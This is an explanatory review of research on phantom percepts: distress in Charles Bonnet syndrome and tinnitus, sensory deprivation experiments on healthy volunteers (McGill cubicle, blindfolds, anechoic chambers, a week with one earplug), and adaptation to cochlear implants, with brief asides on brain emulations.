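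It is harder to tell whether people who hallucinate are unhappier overall than other people with equally poor sight. Jones and colleagues describe one comparison in which the people with hallucinations had worse scores for anxiety, depression and social functioning, even when their sight was mostly intact. Other studies conflict on whether they are more depressed. *Psychological Profile and Visual Function in Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Rellini, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 patients who hallucinated with 97 who did not, all at a low-vision centre in Rome. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, those who hallucinated averaged 5.6 and the others 6.3, a difference well within chance. Anxiety and general distress did not clearly differ either. In one analysis, anxious patients were, if anything, less likely to report hallucinations.

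About 65 per cent of the whole Rome group had at least mild symptoms of depression, so sight loss may account for much of the unhappiness that other studies attribute to hallucinations. But 23 cases are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the team excluded people who were totally blind or had a history of psychiatric illness. Because the questionnaires measured general mental health, a patient who found the hallucinations horrible for ten seconds a week could still have an ordinary score.

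### Why some hallucinations frighten people

The content of a hallucination strongly affects how distressing it is. Veterans who reacted badly often saw threatening things, such as screaming faces or mythological creatures. Jones and colleagues mention grossly distorted faces, and scenes that seem to enclose the viewer and cause claustrophobia. Children can have similar experiences. In *'They're creepy creatures with human-like features'*, Jones, Ditzel-Finn and colleagues (2025) interviewed members of six families with a child aged 7 to 15 who had the syndrome because of an inherited eye disease.

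Stress may change people's hallucinations. One Australian patient used to see intricate blue designs on a white background, but after being evacuated during the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires, the patient saw vivid, gruesome faces instead. In another survey, about half of 45 people said they hallucinated more during the COVID-19 pandemic. For some of them, tiny figures grew larger and became harder to ignore. These accounts come from a single case and from people's memories, so they suggest a link but don't prove one.

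People also react to what they think the hallucination means. Up to 60 per cent of patients are confused at first, according to Altieri and Battaglini. In Menon's interviews, 63 per cent feared that others would think them mentally ill and 33 per cent worried that they were developing dementia or psychosis. If these figures describe the patients who hallucinated in Menon's eye clinic, they come from only about 30 people. Jones and colleagues report that 67 per cent of the 492 people in Cox and ffytche's larger sample had never heard of the syndrome when their hallucinations began, and only half put them down to sight loss. Those with a negative outcome more often blamed serious mental illness, and fewer of them had been warned beforehand.

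Insight therefore has a mixed effect on distress. Someone who believes the strange cat on the sofa is real has little reason to worry, whereas someone who knows that no cat is there may conclude that they are losing their mind. But someone who believes a threatening figure is real has reason to fear it. Researchers can't easily compare people with and without insight within Charles Bonnet syndrome, because doctors give a different diagnosis to people who go on believing in what they see. The contrast with schizophrenia is only weak evidence, since that illness differs in many other ways.

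If fear about the meaning causes much of the distress, a good explanation should help. King's College London quotes ffytche as saying that everyone with the syndrome is relieved or reassured to learn the cause. An Austrian trial of 34 patients found that a psychiatric evaluation helped no more than an explanation from an eye doctor, although a trial that small could have missed a modest difference. But *Visual hallucinations in neurological and ophthalmological disease*, a clinical review, cites Cox and ffytche's survey for its estimate that around a third of patients need more than education and reassurance.

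How long and how often people hallucinate also has some effect. People with a negative outcome in Cox and ffytche's survey had longer and more frequent episodes. Higgins and colleagues measured correlations, which run from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one, ignoring the sign. A bad effect on someone's life had a correlation of 0.20 with the frequency of their hallucinations and 0.16 with their length, though the second could be chance. The correlation was 0.34 with negative mood, meaning how often the person felt things like fear, anger or sadness, and 0.21 with loneliness. These are all weak to moderate, and a model that included mood and loneliness explained only about a tenth of the variation.

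A newer British survey, *Charles Bonnet Syndrome: associations between psychosocial measures and visual hallucination characteristics in the visually impaired* (Walker, Ellett and colleagues, 2026), combined anxiety, depression and loneliness into one score for each of 70 people. Those with worse scores had more frequent, longer, more unpleasant and more distressing hallucinations, regardless of how long they had lived with sight loss. The survey found no association between the score and how much control people had over their hallucinations.

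These surveys cannot show which came first. Frightening hallucinations could make someone anxious and lonely, anxiety could make the hallucinations worse, or a low mood could lead someone to rate everything more harshly. The evidence on how reactions change over time is mixed. Jones and colleagues cite evidence that people who have had the syndrome for a long time do not report worse outcomes, perhaps because they get used to the hallucinations. Among the 115 veterans, new cases were particularly distressed, but those who found their hallucinations bothersome were more likely to have had them for over three years. Both findings could be true if the early fright fades for most people while a minority have frequent, long episodes that never stop bothering them.

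### How many people suffer from tinnitus

The best figures for tinnitus come from a British survey in which Hobeika and colleagues asked about 41,000 people with the condition how much it bothered them. Of these, 29.0 per cent reported no distress, 48.3 per cent mild, 19.0 per cent moderate and 3.7 per cent severe. Moderate or severe distress therefore affected 22.7 per cent of people with tinnitus and about 5 per cent of all participants. Fewer than 1 per cent of all participants had severe distress. Men had tinnitus more often than women, but women with tinnitus reported more distress.

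Aazh (2025), in *Cognitive Behavioural Therapy (CBT) for Managing Tinnitus, Hyperacusis, and Misophonia*, estimates that about 1 in 52 people with tinnitus need intensive psychological treatment. The British figure for severe distress works out to about 1 in 27. Both figures are approximate, but severe distress appears to be uncommon among people who hear phantom sounds. Because tinnitus is so common, even 1 in 52 is a very large number of people.

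### Loud tinnitus and distressing tinnitus

The clearest evidence that the strength of a phantom percept and the distress it causes do not always match is a German tinnitus survey from 2010. Wallhäusser-Franke, Brade and colleagues posted a 256-item questionnaire to all 13,349 patient members of the German Tinnitus Association and analysed 4,705 replies in *Tinnitus: Distinguishing between Subjectively Perceived Loudness and Tinnitus-Related Distress* (2012). People rated the loudness of their tinnitus from 0 (audible only in silence) to 10 (louder than all external sounds). A separate questionnaire measured distress from 0 to 24, with scores of 7 or less counted as mild and 19 or more as severe.

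Loudness and distress had a correlation of 0.524, so people's rank on loudness accounts for only about a quarter (0.27) of the variation in their rank on distress. Loud tinnitus (8 or more) often caused moderate or severe distress, but 209 people with loud tinnitus, roughly one in six, had only mild distress. Quiet tinnitus (2 or less) seldom caused severe distress, which affected only 13 of the nearly 380 people who had it.

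The 13 people with quiet but very distressing tinnitus had an average depression score of 13.3 out of 27, compared with 4.0 for the 209 with loud but mild tinnitus. The whole sample shows a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of each group with each characteristic.

| Characteristic | Quiet tinnitus | Loud tinnitus | Mild distress | Severe distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of tinnitus all the time | 49.3 | 92.3 | 70.9 | 91.6 |
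| Hearing impairment in both ears | 26.6 | 56.7 | 39.8 | 54.3 |
| Sleep problems | 60.4 | 83.9 | 60.9 | 94.8 |
| Severe depression score | 5.3 | 20.0 | 1.5 | 42.6 |
| Severe anxiety score | 3.0 | 14.0 | 0.8 | 32.1 |

Hearing loss in both ears and constant awareness of tinnitus are more strongly linked to how loud the tinnitus is than to how much distress it causes, while depression and anxiety are more strongly linked to distress. The odds of a severe depression score were 48 times higher with severe distress than with mild distress, but only 4.5 times higher with loud tinnitus than with quiet tinnitus. Some of the link between distress and depression may arise because the questionnaires for both ask people how they have been feeling.

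Loudness and distress also changed differently over time. By people's own reports, tinnitus had become louder since it began for 34.9 per cent and quieter for only 7.7 per cent. Distress had fallen for 28.4 per cent and risen for 25.4 per cent. Many people apparently become less distressed even though the sound has not become quieter.

Among hearing aid users, 29.9 per cent said the aid made their tinnitus quieter and 5.1 per cent said it made it louder. In the group with severe distress, the figures were 16.0 and 10.8 per cent. Restored sound may help people in severe distress less, or they may judge the same change more pessimistically.

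Members of a patient association are not typical of people with tinnitus, so the German figures are probably a bad guide to how many people suffer. In this sample 13.4 per cent had severe distress, compared with 3.7 per cent in the British survey, although the two used different scales. The sampling matters less for the gap between loudness and distress, because that finding depends on comparing members with one another.

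### Fear, sleep and mood

Low mood and poor sleep are associated with distressing tinnitus, but tinnitus could cause both. Hobeika and colleagues had answers from the same people nine years apart, which helps with this problem. Their statistical model of severity relied mainly on neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), hearing, mood and sleep. Removing any one of these made little difference because the others carried much of the same information. The model explained only 9.2 per cent of the variation in distress at one point in time, but it did well at predicting who would go from no distress to severe distress, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.62 at predicting who would recover from severe distress.

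A short version with six yes-or-no questions, two about hearing, one about sleep and three about mental health, scored 0.78 for predicting the same change to severe distress. The people who became distressed had answered before their tinnitus upset them, so the distress can't have caused the poor sleep or worry they reported. Another factor, such as a long illness, could still have caused the poor sleep, worry and distress. Hearing predicted who had tinnitus, while mood, neuroticism and sleep predicted only how much it bothered them.

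In one psychological model of tinnitus distress that Aazh describes, a person first interprets the sound as a catastrophe. They may think that it comes from a tumour, that it will drive them crazy or that they can no longer cope. This frightens them, so they start to avoid silence and check whether the sound is still there. Checking makes the tinnitus more noticeable, and avoidance prevents them from finding out that they could have coped. According to the model, someone who decides that the sound is harmless carries on as usual and gets used to it. In Aazh's own version, the person first reacts automatically, for example by being startled or irritated, and their thoughts then make the reaction better or worse.

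This account fits the surveys, although they test only some of its steps. Aazh and a colleague analysed data from 620 patients with tinnitus, an intolerance of ordinary sounds, or both. Loudness had no direct link with depression once they took account of how much the tinnitus affected the person's life. This result fits the model, but it could also arise because depressed people report a greater effect on their lives. In the model, loss of control is a belief about coping. Patients often describe feeling helpless or trapped, but it's hard to separate that belief from the distress it is supposed to cause.

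### Changing the distress without changing the sound

Treatment trials are better evidence because researchers change the person's thoughts and habits and observe the result. In cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, patients learn to notice and test the beliefs that keep them distressed. For example, a patient who expects to panic without earplugs might go out without them and see what happens.

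Hesser and colleagues reviewed 15 randomised trials with 1,091 participants and, as Aazh summarises, found an average effect of 0.70 in favour of the therapy over no treatment. This is the difference between the groups' average scores for the effect of tinnitus on their lives, divided by the typical spread of scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient ends up better off than about three quarters of untreated ones. The effect was 0.44 against other treatments, which is a fairer comparison because it removes some of the benefit of getting attention from a professional. A later review of 28 studies with 2,733 participants concluded more cautiously that the therapy may reduce the effect of tinnitus on patients' lives. Five trials also found that it improved sleep.

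Tinnitus loudness does not seem to change with distress. Wallhäusser-Franke and colleagues cite trials and a systematic review as evidence that cognitive behavioural therapy, which can reduce distress, does not alter how loud the tinnitus seems. They also mention that electrical stimulation over part of the front of the brain temporarily made tinnitus quieter without changing distress. That result is much weaker evidence than the therapy trials because it comes from a small pilot study whose participants knew which treatment they were getting.

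In the therapy trials, patients know they are having therapy, and the main outcome is a questionnaire about how they feel, so some may report less distress because they expect or want to improve. But if that were the whole explanation, one might expect them to report quieter tinnitus too. Not everyone benefits, and Aazh notes that some patients are still distressed after finishing treatment.

### Relying on what people report

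The intensity of a phantom percept is therefore a poor guide to how much it troubles someone, even when it can be measured exactly. In an emulation, an engineer might be able to read the strength of a phantom sound from the activity of the simulated auditory cortex. To judge how distressing the sound was, the engineer would also need to know how the emulation interpreted it, how well the emulation slept and whether it was already anxious.

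No instrument measures distress directly, or even how loud tinnitus seems to the person. Clinicians can ask patients to match their tinnitus to an external tone, but the match depends on the patient's judgement and may differ from the patient's own rating of loudness. Brain scans of people with distressing tinnitus show altered activity in areas involved in emotion, such as the amygdala and insula, but researchers can identify those people only by asking them.

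Mood affects these answers, as Higgins and colleagues point out, and embarrassment stops many people from answering at all. The review *Quality of life in age-related macular degeneration* describes a survey in which only 122 of the 282 people with macular disease who had hallucinated had told a health professional. People who fear they are going mad may be the least willing to mention their hallucinations, so the doctors who came to regard the syndrome as harmless may not have heard from the most distressed patients.

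## Experiments that remove sight and sound from volunteers

Patients with phantom percepts are often old, ill or worried, and any of these could contribute to what they see and hear. Experiments on healthy volunteers avoid most of these complications and show that losing normal input is enough to make many people hallucinate. In the main experiments that lasted for days and counted cases, roughly six to eight in ten participants saw or heard something that was not there, and the share was higher in a well-known study of silence. The first phantom appeared after a few minutes to several days, and usually went away soon after normal input returned. It is less clear how much the researchers' instructions contributed, and why some volunteers hated the experience while others enjoyed it.

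Because healthy eyes and ears keep sending signals in darkness and silence, these volunteers had reduced or unpatterned input, not absent input.

### The McGill cubicle

In 1954 Bexton, Heron and Scott of McGill University in Montreal reported an experiment in which they paid people to lie on a bed and do nothing. Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, repeated their method almost unchanged and described it in detail. Each volunteer lay in a small cubicle lit day and night. A translucent mask, worn even during meals, let in diffuse light but hid all shapes. Cotton gloves, and cardboard cuffs reaching from the elbows past the fingertips, limited touch. The hum of fans and an air conditioner covered outside noise. Doane's 13 main volunteers were male students who earned 20 dollars a day and agreed to stay for three to six days.

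Nine of the 13 volunteers hallucinated. In the earlier McGill work, 18 of the 29 people hallucinated at times the researchers could establish. Seven others could not say when their experiences had happened or whether they had been awake, and four were confident that they had seen nothing.

The hallucinations usually began as patches of light, streaks or thin lines. Some volunteers went on to see patterns like floral wallpaper, then objects such as animals, ships or printed words, and a few saw landscapes or groups of people doing things. The images often filled the whole visual field, and some people could look around a scene by moving their eyes. Volunteers had little control over what they saw. When Doane asked one man to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle upside down.

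The first hallucination came after an average of 30.6 hours in Doane's group and 33.0 hours in the earlier one. Individual times ranged from half an hour to 85 hours, and half of the 18 earlier volunteers had hallucinated by the twentieth hour. The averages leave out anyone who went home before hallucinating, so they probably understate the typical delay. Ten of the 18 reported complex hallucinations, which started between 20 and 80.5 hours after they entered the cubicle.

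Doane thought that nerve cells become more sensitive when they lose their input, starting with those closest to the loss. If so, simple images, which depend on the first visual areas of the cortex, should appear before complex ones. They mostly did, although two of the ten had complex hallucinations from the start. But simple hallucinations might also tend to appear first just because they are more common.

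Another four students wore the mask but could walk about, talk and listen to the radio. Two of them hallucinated, and one of the two first did so while walking outdoors. So losing visual pattern can cause hallucinations without solitude, silence or bed rest, though four people are too few to show whether those conditions add to the effect. In the main group, hallucinations increased when the volunteers were active or physically uncomfortable.

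After taking off the mask, all 13 of the main volunteers saw the real world wrongly, which by the definitions above is illusion and not hallucination. For 12 of them the scene moved by itself, often shimmering like air over a hot road. Eleven saw parallel lines as curved, and some felt sick. Most of these effects passed within 20 minutes, but some lasted several hours. Some people who had never hallucinated also had these distortions, so the two may have separate causes. Doane suggested that the brain needs normal patterns to maintain what it has learned about seeing, and pointed out that wearing distorting lenses for long enough can also disrupt that learning.

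### Blank light compared with darkness

The McGill mask produced a Ganzfeld (German for "whole field"), which is uniform light with no edges or shapes, often combined with a steady hum or hiss. A simpler way to make one is to put half a ping-pong ball over each eye and play white noise, a hiss that mixes all pitches at random. A Ganzfeld is the closest healthy volunteers come to noisy input, because their eyes and ears receive plenty of stimulation that contains no information. The match is only rough for vision, since uniform light is not random.

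Doane tested whether the hallucinations depended on light. Two of the 13 main volunteers wore opaque masks that kept them in total darkness until near the end, and only one of them hallucinated during that time. When Doane swapped the opaque masks for translucent ones, both reported hallucinations almost at once. Doane also put five people who were already hallucinating into complete darkness. Their images became more vivid for a few minutes and then faded. Within two hours, the images had disappeared in three people and weakened greatly in the other two.

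This result suggests that meaningless stimulation can maintain hallucinations that fade in darkness. In a thesis on sensory deprivation, Samson (1966) similarly concluded that, in most of the evidence, strong unpatterned stimulation seemed to have more drastic effects than removing stimulation, except in extreme set-ups such as immersion in water. Samson offered two explanations. The eye may be more active by itself in the dark than under uniform light, so darkness deprives the brain of less input. People are also more used to darkness.

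Doane's comparison doesn't settle the question, because it involved only seven people, all of whom could tell which condition they were in. Later blindfold experiments in complete darkness also produced hallucinations in most participants. Still, it seems wrong to assume that hallucinations get steadily worse as the signal shrinks. The German patients who hallucinated only with their eyes open are another reason to doubt this.

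The evidence on random sound comes from experiments in which people listen to noise and report any voices or music they hear. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel and Mason, 2015) summarises several of them. In one, people from families with a higher risk of psychosis more often heard things in random noise. In another, by Merckelbach and van de Ven, the best predictor of such reports was fantasy proneness, a tendency to become absorbed in vivid daydreams. They suspected that fantasy-prone people say yes to odd questions whether or not they have heard anything. Even when the reports are honest, a voice heard in a hiss could count as an illusion rather than a hallucination, because the person is misperceiving a real sound.

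### What volunteers expected

By the early 1960s, sensory deprivation was well known to make people hallucinate, and volunteers could often guess what the researchers were hoping for. Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested what such expectations could do without any deprivation. They recruited 20 male students and left each alone for four hours in a well-lit room with two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and a thermos of iced water. The students could walk about and hear voices, cars and birdsong.

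The setup gave ten of the students reason to expect trouble. An experimenter in a white coat asked about their medical history and had them sign a forbidding release form, with a tray of drugs and instruments labelled "Emergency Tray" in full view. The instructions mentioned a doctor nearby, and the room contained a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". The other ten met an experimenter in ordinary clothes, who told them that they were a comparison group and could knock on the window to get out. The experimenter told both groups that hallucinations were not unusual and asked them to report any they had.

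The two groups differed significantly in how disturbed they appeared and on several of the ten tests that Orne and Scheibe had borrowed from earlier deprivation studies. According to Daniel and Mason, the group with the button reported many more perceptual oddities and emotional disturbances, including greater anxiety. The "panic button" has since become shorthand for this result, but the button was introduced together with the white coat, the form and the tray, so the experiment cannot show how much the button contributed. Because neither group was deprived, the experiment shows that expectation can produce some of the same effects as deprivation, but not how much deprivation adds.

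A much larger American project did include a comparison group. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) describes research for the US Army, which was interested partly because of reports about American prisoners in the Korean War. Of 551 soldiers, 401 volunteered to spend four days alone in a dark, soundproof cubicle. The researchers chose 176 of the volunteers at random for the cubicle and another 176 for normal life.

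The men in the cubicles often reported vivid images, but the comparison group reported equally frequent and vivid images when they spent a brief time in the dark. The images also did not become more frequent or intense over the days, which contradicts the McGill account of a slow build-up. The Army study had far more participants, and the McGill team never checked what people outside the experiment would see after a few minutes behind the mask.

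The findings may differ because the slow build-up happens only under blank light. The Army men were in darkness, where Doane also found that hallucinations faded. Or the Army's measure may have counted the faint colours and shapes that almost anyone notices in the dark, which would hide any increase in the rarer, more complex hallucinations. Either way, the study is a good reason not to count everything that volunteers see in the dark as an effect of prolonged deprivation. Orne and Scheibe also cite an experiment by Kandel, Myers and Murphy in which telling people to expect hallucinations significantly changed how often they had them.

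### Blindfolds

For several decades after this, few researchers tried to induce hallucinations by deprivation. Interest revived with a blindfold study at a Boston hospital, designed mainly to find out how the brain adapts to losing vision. Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, blindfolded 13 healthy people aged 18 to 35 for 96 hours over five days. The blindfold blocked all light but let participants open and move their eyes, and photographic paper inside it would have revealed any cheating. They could hear, talk, walk around and visit the gym. Some spent hours a day learning Braille.

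Ten of the 13 blindfolded volunteers had visual hallucinations, while none of the 18 people in the comparison groups, who wore no blindfold, did. One of the ten saw only flashing lights, three had only complex hallucinations and six had both. All ten knew that what they saw was not real, and none could make an image come or go at will. Nobody reported phantom sounds or touches. The hallucinations stopped when the blindfold came off in nine cases and within hours in the tenth.

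Merabet and colleagues say the hallucinations generally started after the first day, but their descriptions of individual cases suggest an earlier start. Three people first hallucinated within a few hours, two after 12 hours and two within 24 hours. They clearly describe a later start for only one person, on the fourth day.

Many of the images fitted the volunteer's situation. One woman saw a green face with big eyes when she stood in front of what she knew was a mirror. Another felt she could see the water jug she was lifting, and a third saw her own arms leave a trail of light as she moved them. A man listening to Mozart's *Requiem* saw a skull and then someone in a ceremonial mask. Predictive processing explains these cases better than random firing does, because touch, movement, sound or memory could have shaped what the brain expected.

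Merabet and colleagues took some care to avoid suggesting hallucinations to participants. They gave everyone a tape recorder and asked them to record their thoughts and feelings in general, without explaining why or mentioning hallucinations. The comparison groups also help, although they are a limited control for suggestion because people without a blindfold have no reason to expect to see things. Participants could still have guessed the purpose, but they are unlikely to have reported something as specific as a face shaped exactly like Elvis Presley's in a splotch of light just to please a researcher.

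Hallucinations do not seem to stop when blindfolding lasts longer. *Graphical illustration and functional neuroimaging of visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding* (Sireteanu, Oertel and colleagues, 2008) reports brain scans of a healthy 37-year-old woman who hallucinated during three weeks of blindfolding. Merabet and colleagues also mention old hospital data on 98 patients whose eyes were covered around the time of surgery. Hallucinations affected 30 per cent of the 88 cataract patients, who wore patches for 24 hours, and all ten patients with detached retinas, who wore them for weeks. Longer covering may explain the difference, but the patients ranged in age from 8 to 88 and the researchers did not rule out the effects of medicines or psychiatric illness.

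### Minutes in a dark, silent chamber

Removing both sight and sound seems to work much faster, although these studies used a different measure. Mason and Brady (2009) put 19 healthy people for 15 minutes in a dark anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb sound so that almost no outside noise or echo reaches the ear. Some had scored high on a questionnaire about hallucination-like experiences in everyday life, and the others low. Afterwards everyone answered questions about perceptual distortions, paranoia, low mood and similar experiences in the chamber, and again after a break.

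Both groups reported more of these experiences in the chamber. According to the Mind Hacks blog post *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009), the distortions were much greater among people who already tended to hallucinate. The post also points out that Mason and Brady gave their volunteers a panic button, and Bell made the same criticism in a journal the next year. Bell added that people prone to hallucinations also tend to be anxious, and Mason and Brady had not measured anxiety.

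Daniel and Mason designed their follow-up to answer these points. They sent a questionnaire to everyone at their university and, from 562 replies, chose 24 people with high scores for hallucination-proneness and 22 with low scores. Each person sat in the chamber for 25 minutes. The researchers replaced the panic button with a one-way microphone, so volunteers who wanted to leave only had to speak. They also measured anxiety, fantasy proneness and suggestibility. To measure suggestibility, they read people a story and counted how often they gave in to misleading questions about it.

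The table shows average scores on the main questionnaire (range 0 to 144), its section on perceptual distortions, and a separate scale of current anxiety.

| Measure | High-scoring group, normal conditions | High-scoring group, chamber | Low-scoring group, normal conditions | Low-scoring group, chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All psychosis-like experiences | 43.0 | 53.9 | 17.5 | 29.6 |
| Perceptual distortions | 3.8 | 12.3 | 1.1 | 7.0 |
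| Anxiety | 40.2 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 33.4 |

Perceptual distortions rose steeply in both groups, while anxiety barely changed. The rise remained after Daniel and Mason controlled for anxiety, fantasy proneness and sex. Suggestibility was not clearly associated with higher scores. Unlike Mason and Brady, Daniel and Mason found no increase in paranoia. This may be partly because they removed the panic button, though the two studies also differed in other ways.

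Daniel and Mason's model predicted people's scores in the chamber, not how much the scores had risen. Their figures therefore support a weaker claim than their conclusion that hallucination-proneness was the best predictor of the increase in these experiences. Overall scores rose by about 11 points in the prone group and 12 in the other. The prone group began far higher and stayed higher, but its scores rose somewhat more only for perceptual distortions.

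Suggestion may still have influenced the answers. The researchers told volunteers that there was a small risk of stress or "unusual sensory experiences", and Orne and Scheibe had listed microphones among the cues that lead people to expect something odd. Everyone also answered the questions about the chamber before those about normal conditions, so any effect of the order would look like an effect of deprivation. The questionnaire measures how strongly people endorse odd experiences, so it cannot show how many hallucinated.

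### Silent rooms and a week with one earplug

Phantom sounds are the quickest to appear. People with normal hearing often begin to hear ringing, buzzing or humming after several minutes in a soundproof booth or an anechoic chamber. In the best-known study, Heller and Bergman (1953) found phantom sounds in about 94 per cent of such people. Schaette, Turtle and Munro (2012), in *Reversible Induction of Phantom Auditory Sensations through Simulated Unilateral Hearing Loss*, note that the descriptions closely match those of tinnitus patients, and that the sounds disappear when people leave the room. Some of the sounds may be real, since people in a very quiet room can hear their own pulse and breathing. Volunteers who know the experiment is about sound will also be listening hard.

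A few minutes in a silent room is too short for homeostatic plasticity, which takes hours to days, to explain the sounds people hear there. The simplest alternative is that people notice activity that everyday noise usually covers up. Schaette and colleagues object that people normally hear the resting activity of the auditory nerve as silence, so something further along in the brain must change before anyone hears it as a sound. That objection is weaker for people who have rarely been anywhere truly silent, because their brains may never have had to treat resting activity alone as silence.

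To mimic ordinary hearing loss more closely, Schaette and colleagues asked 18 people aged 20 to 28 to wear a silicone plug in one ear for seven days. The plug reduced low-pitched sounds by less than 10 decibels and sounds of 3 to 4 kilohertz by more than 30, roughly like a mild loss of high-pitched hearing. It did not affect the auditory nerve's resting activity, and the other ear worked as usual.

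Fourteen of the 18 heard phantom sounds during the week. Most described ringing, humming or buzzing, but one person at first heard trains and whistles. Eleven still had a phantom on the seventh day and compared it with test tones played to the other ear. On average, the phantom was most like tones of 8 and 12 kilohertz, in the high range where the plug blocked the most sound.

Schaette and colleagues say that the phantom disappeared in every case when the plug came out, but in their detailed results four people were still aware of a sound at the end of that day. One heard phantom sounds the next day, and nobody did a week later. This quick and complete recovery suggests that the change in the brain is easy to reverse after a week with the plug in, though it doesn't show that the same would be true after years.

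The study's weak point is that suggestion may have influenced the volunteers' reports. The researchers told them in advance that they might hear phantom sounds, though without using the word "tinnitus", and nobody wore a dummy plug because people would notice that it blocked nothing. But the idea for the study came from earlier earplug experiments whose participants had often complained of ringing after several days, apparently without being asked to look out for it. Suggestion also can't easily explain why the pitch of the phantom matched the pitches that the plug blocked, because few people would know which pitches those were.

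### How soon phantoms begin

The table lists the experiments by how soon the first phantom percept or perceptual distortion could appear.

| Condition | Participants | Length | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent room, as Schaette and colleagues describe it | People with normal hearing | Minutes | After several minutes |
| Dark, silent chamber, Mason and Brady | 19 | 15 minutes | Distortions within 15 minutes |
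| Dark, silent chamber, Daniel and Mason | 46 | 25 minutes | Distortions within 25 minutes |
| McGill cubicle, Doane | 13 | 3 to 6 days planned | 0.5 to 55 hours, average 30.6 |
| Blindfold, Merabet and colleagues | 13 | 96 hours | A few hours to the fourth day |
| McGill cubicle, earlier volunteers | 29 | Up to 135 hours | 9 to 85 hours, average 33.0 |
| One earplug, Schaette and colleagues | 18 | 7 days | Some time during the week |

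Simple sounds and distortions can start within minutes, while formed images usually take hours or days. The studies differ too much for an exact comparison. Researchers asked people detailed questions after less than half an hour in the chamber, so they probably recalled small oddities that a McGill volunteer would not have mentioned on the second day.

Healthy people can hallucinate faces and buildings within a day or two of putting on a blindfold, so the long delay before some patients develop Charles Bonnet syndrome probably reflects the slow decline of their sight more than slow adaptation in the brain.

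### Misery in the cubicle and calm in the tank

Many volunteers found the early isolation studies unpleasant. Heron (1957), in *The pathology of boredom*, described impaired thinking and childish emotional responses at McGill. *Sensory Deprivation*, an early psychiatric review, lists oppression, depression, and an intense desire for stimulation and movement among the common effects. All the men in the Army's cubicle experiment found it unpleasant, and more than a third asked to leave early. They were bored and restless, lost track of time, and had unrealistic fears.

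Flotation tanks remove at least as much input, and people pay to use them. The person floats on warm, salty water in the dark and quiet, usually for about an hour, and many find it calming. Flotation has much the same origin as the cubicle. In 1956 Lilly immersed people in water at body temperature, with a mask for breathing, and Samson counted this among the procedures with the most drastic effects. By 1991 restricted stimulation had come to be widely regarded as beneficial, so Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill, in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, thought Orne and Scheibe's result worth re-examining.

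Duration is an obvious difference between the experiments. An hour in a tank leaves little time for boredom to build up, while the Army men became steadily more restless over four days and tended to be very restless before asking to leave. Anxiety also stayed about the same during the 25 minutes in Daniel and Mason's chamber, and nobody asked to come out. But duration can't fully explain the difference in distress, because Merabet's volunteers wore blindfolds for about as long as the Army men stayed in their cubicles, and most described their hallucinations as pleasant and amusing. One woman thought hers were prettier than anything she had ever seen. The blindfolded volunteers had company and things to do, but two of the ten still had a bad time, one because the green face frightened her and the other because he had trouble walking around hallucinated obstacles.

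Choice probably matters as well, but the men in the Army experiment all disliked it even though they had volunteered and could leave whenever they asked. It may matter whether someone wants the experience or merely agrees to put up with it. *Sensory Deprivation* mentions explorers who accepted such conditions willingly and prisoners who had no choice, but the two groups also differed in danger, punishment and much else.

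Expectation has the best experimental support of the three, because Orne and Scheibe varied it while keeping the room and the four-hour duration the same. Students who were shown an emergency tray and an alarm became distressed, even though they had a sandwich and could hear birds outside. Someone who buys an hour in a tank, by contrast, expects to relax. No experiment of this kind has shown how much a reassuring introduction would help someone facing four days in the dark.

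## Implants, restored senses and distorted input

People with sensory implants receive plenty of patterned input, but in a format their brains never learned, whereas volunteers behind a mask or in a silent chamber receive too little pattern. An emulation would be in a similar position to implant users if its builder fed converted camera or microphone signals into its simulated nerves, and researchers have already done something like this by feeding game images to models of the fly. Adults who once had normal hearing or sight usually learn to use such input within months, and the odd things they perceive are mostly illusions, not hallucinations. People who never had the sense, or lost it in infancy, find learning to use the input much harder.

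### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant uses 12 to 22 electrodes to do the job of thousands of inner hair cells. A microphone behind the ear picks up sound, and a processor splits it into frequency bands, one for each electrode. The processor keeps the rise and fall in each band's loudness, discards most of the finer detail of the sound wave, and sends the result through the skin to a receiver under the scalp. Each electrode then emits rapid electrical pulses that get stronger as its band gets louder. The electrodes lie in a row along the cochlea, so different bands stimulate places that normally respond to different pitches. Because the current spreads, neighbouring electrodes stimulate many of the same nerve fibres, and users rarely benefit from more than about eight separate channels.

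Sounds heard through a cochlear implant usually have the wrong pitch as well. The row of electrodes tends to stop short of the deepest part of the cochlea, which handles the lowest tones, so the brain receives low sounds through fibres that used to carry higher ones.

Clinicians usually switch a cochlear implant on a few weeks after surgery. Many new users hear beeps, buzzing or crackling at first, and say that voices sound like robots or cartoon characters. Some can pick out words on the first day, while others notice only the rhythm of speech. For adults who lost their hearing after learning to talk, speech understanding usually improves most in the first three to six months, and many can eventually hold a conversation in a quiet room without reading lips. Adults who were born deaf generally gain much less.

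Experiments on people with normal hearing help explain why such a crude signal works. In *Speech Recognition with Primarily Temporal Cues*, Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995) replaced the detail in recorded speech with a few bands of noise that kept only the changes in loudness. After some practice, listeners understood most of the speech with three or four bands. In *Adaptation by normal listeners to upward spectral shifts of speech*, Rosen, Faulkner and Wilkinson (1999) also moved the bands to the wrong pitches, as an implant does. Listeners at first understood about 1 per cent of the words in sentences, compared with 64 per cent when the pitches were right. After three hours of training, they understood about 30 per cent.

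The pitch a user hears from an electrode can also change. In *Changes in Pitch with a Cochlear Implant Over Time* (2007), Reiss, Turner and colleagues followed implant users who still had some natural hearing with which to compare the electrode's pitch. For some, the pitch shifted by as much as two octaves over several years, often towards the frequencies the processor had assigned to that electrode.

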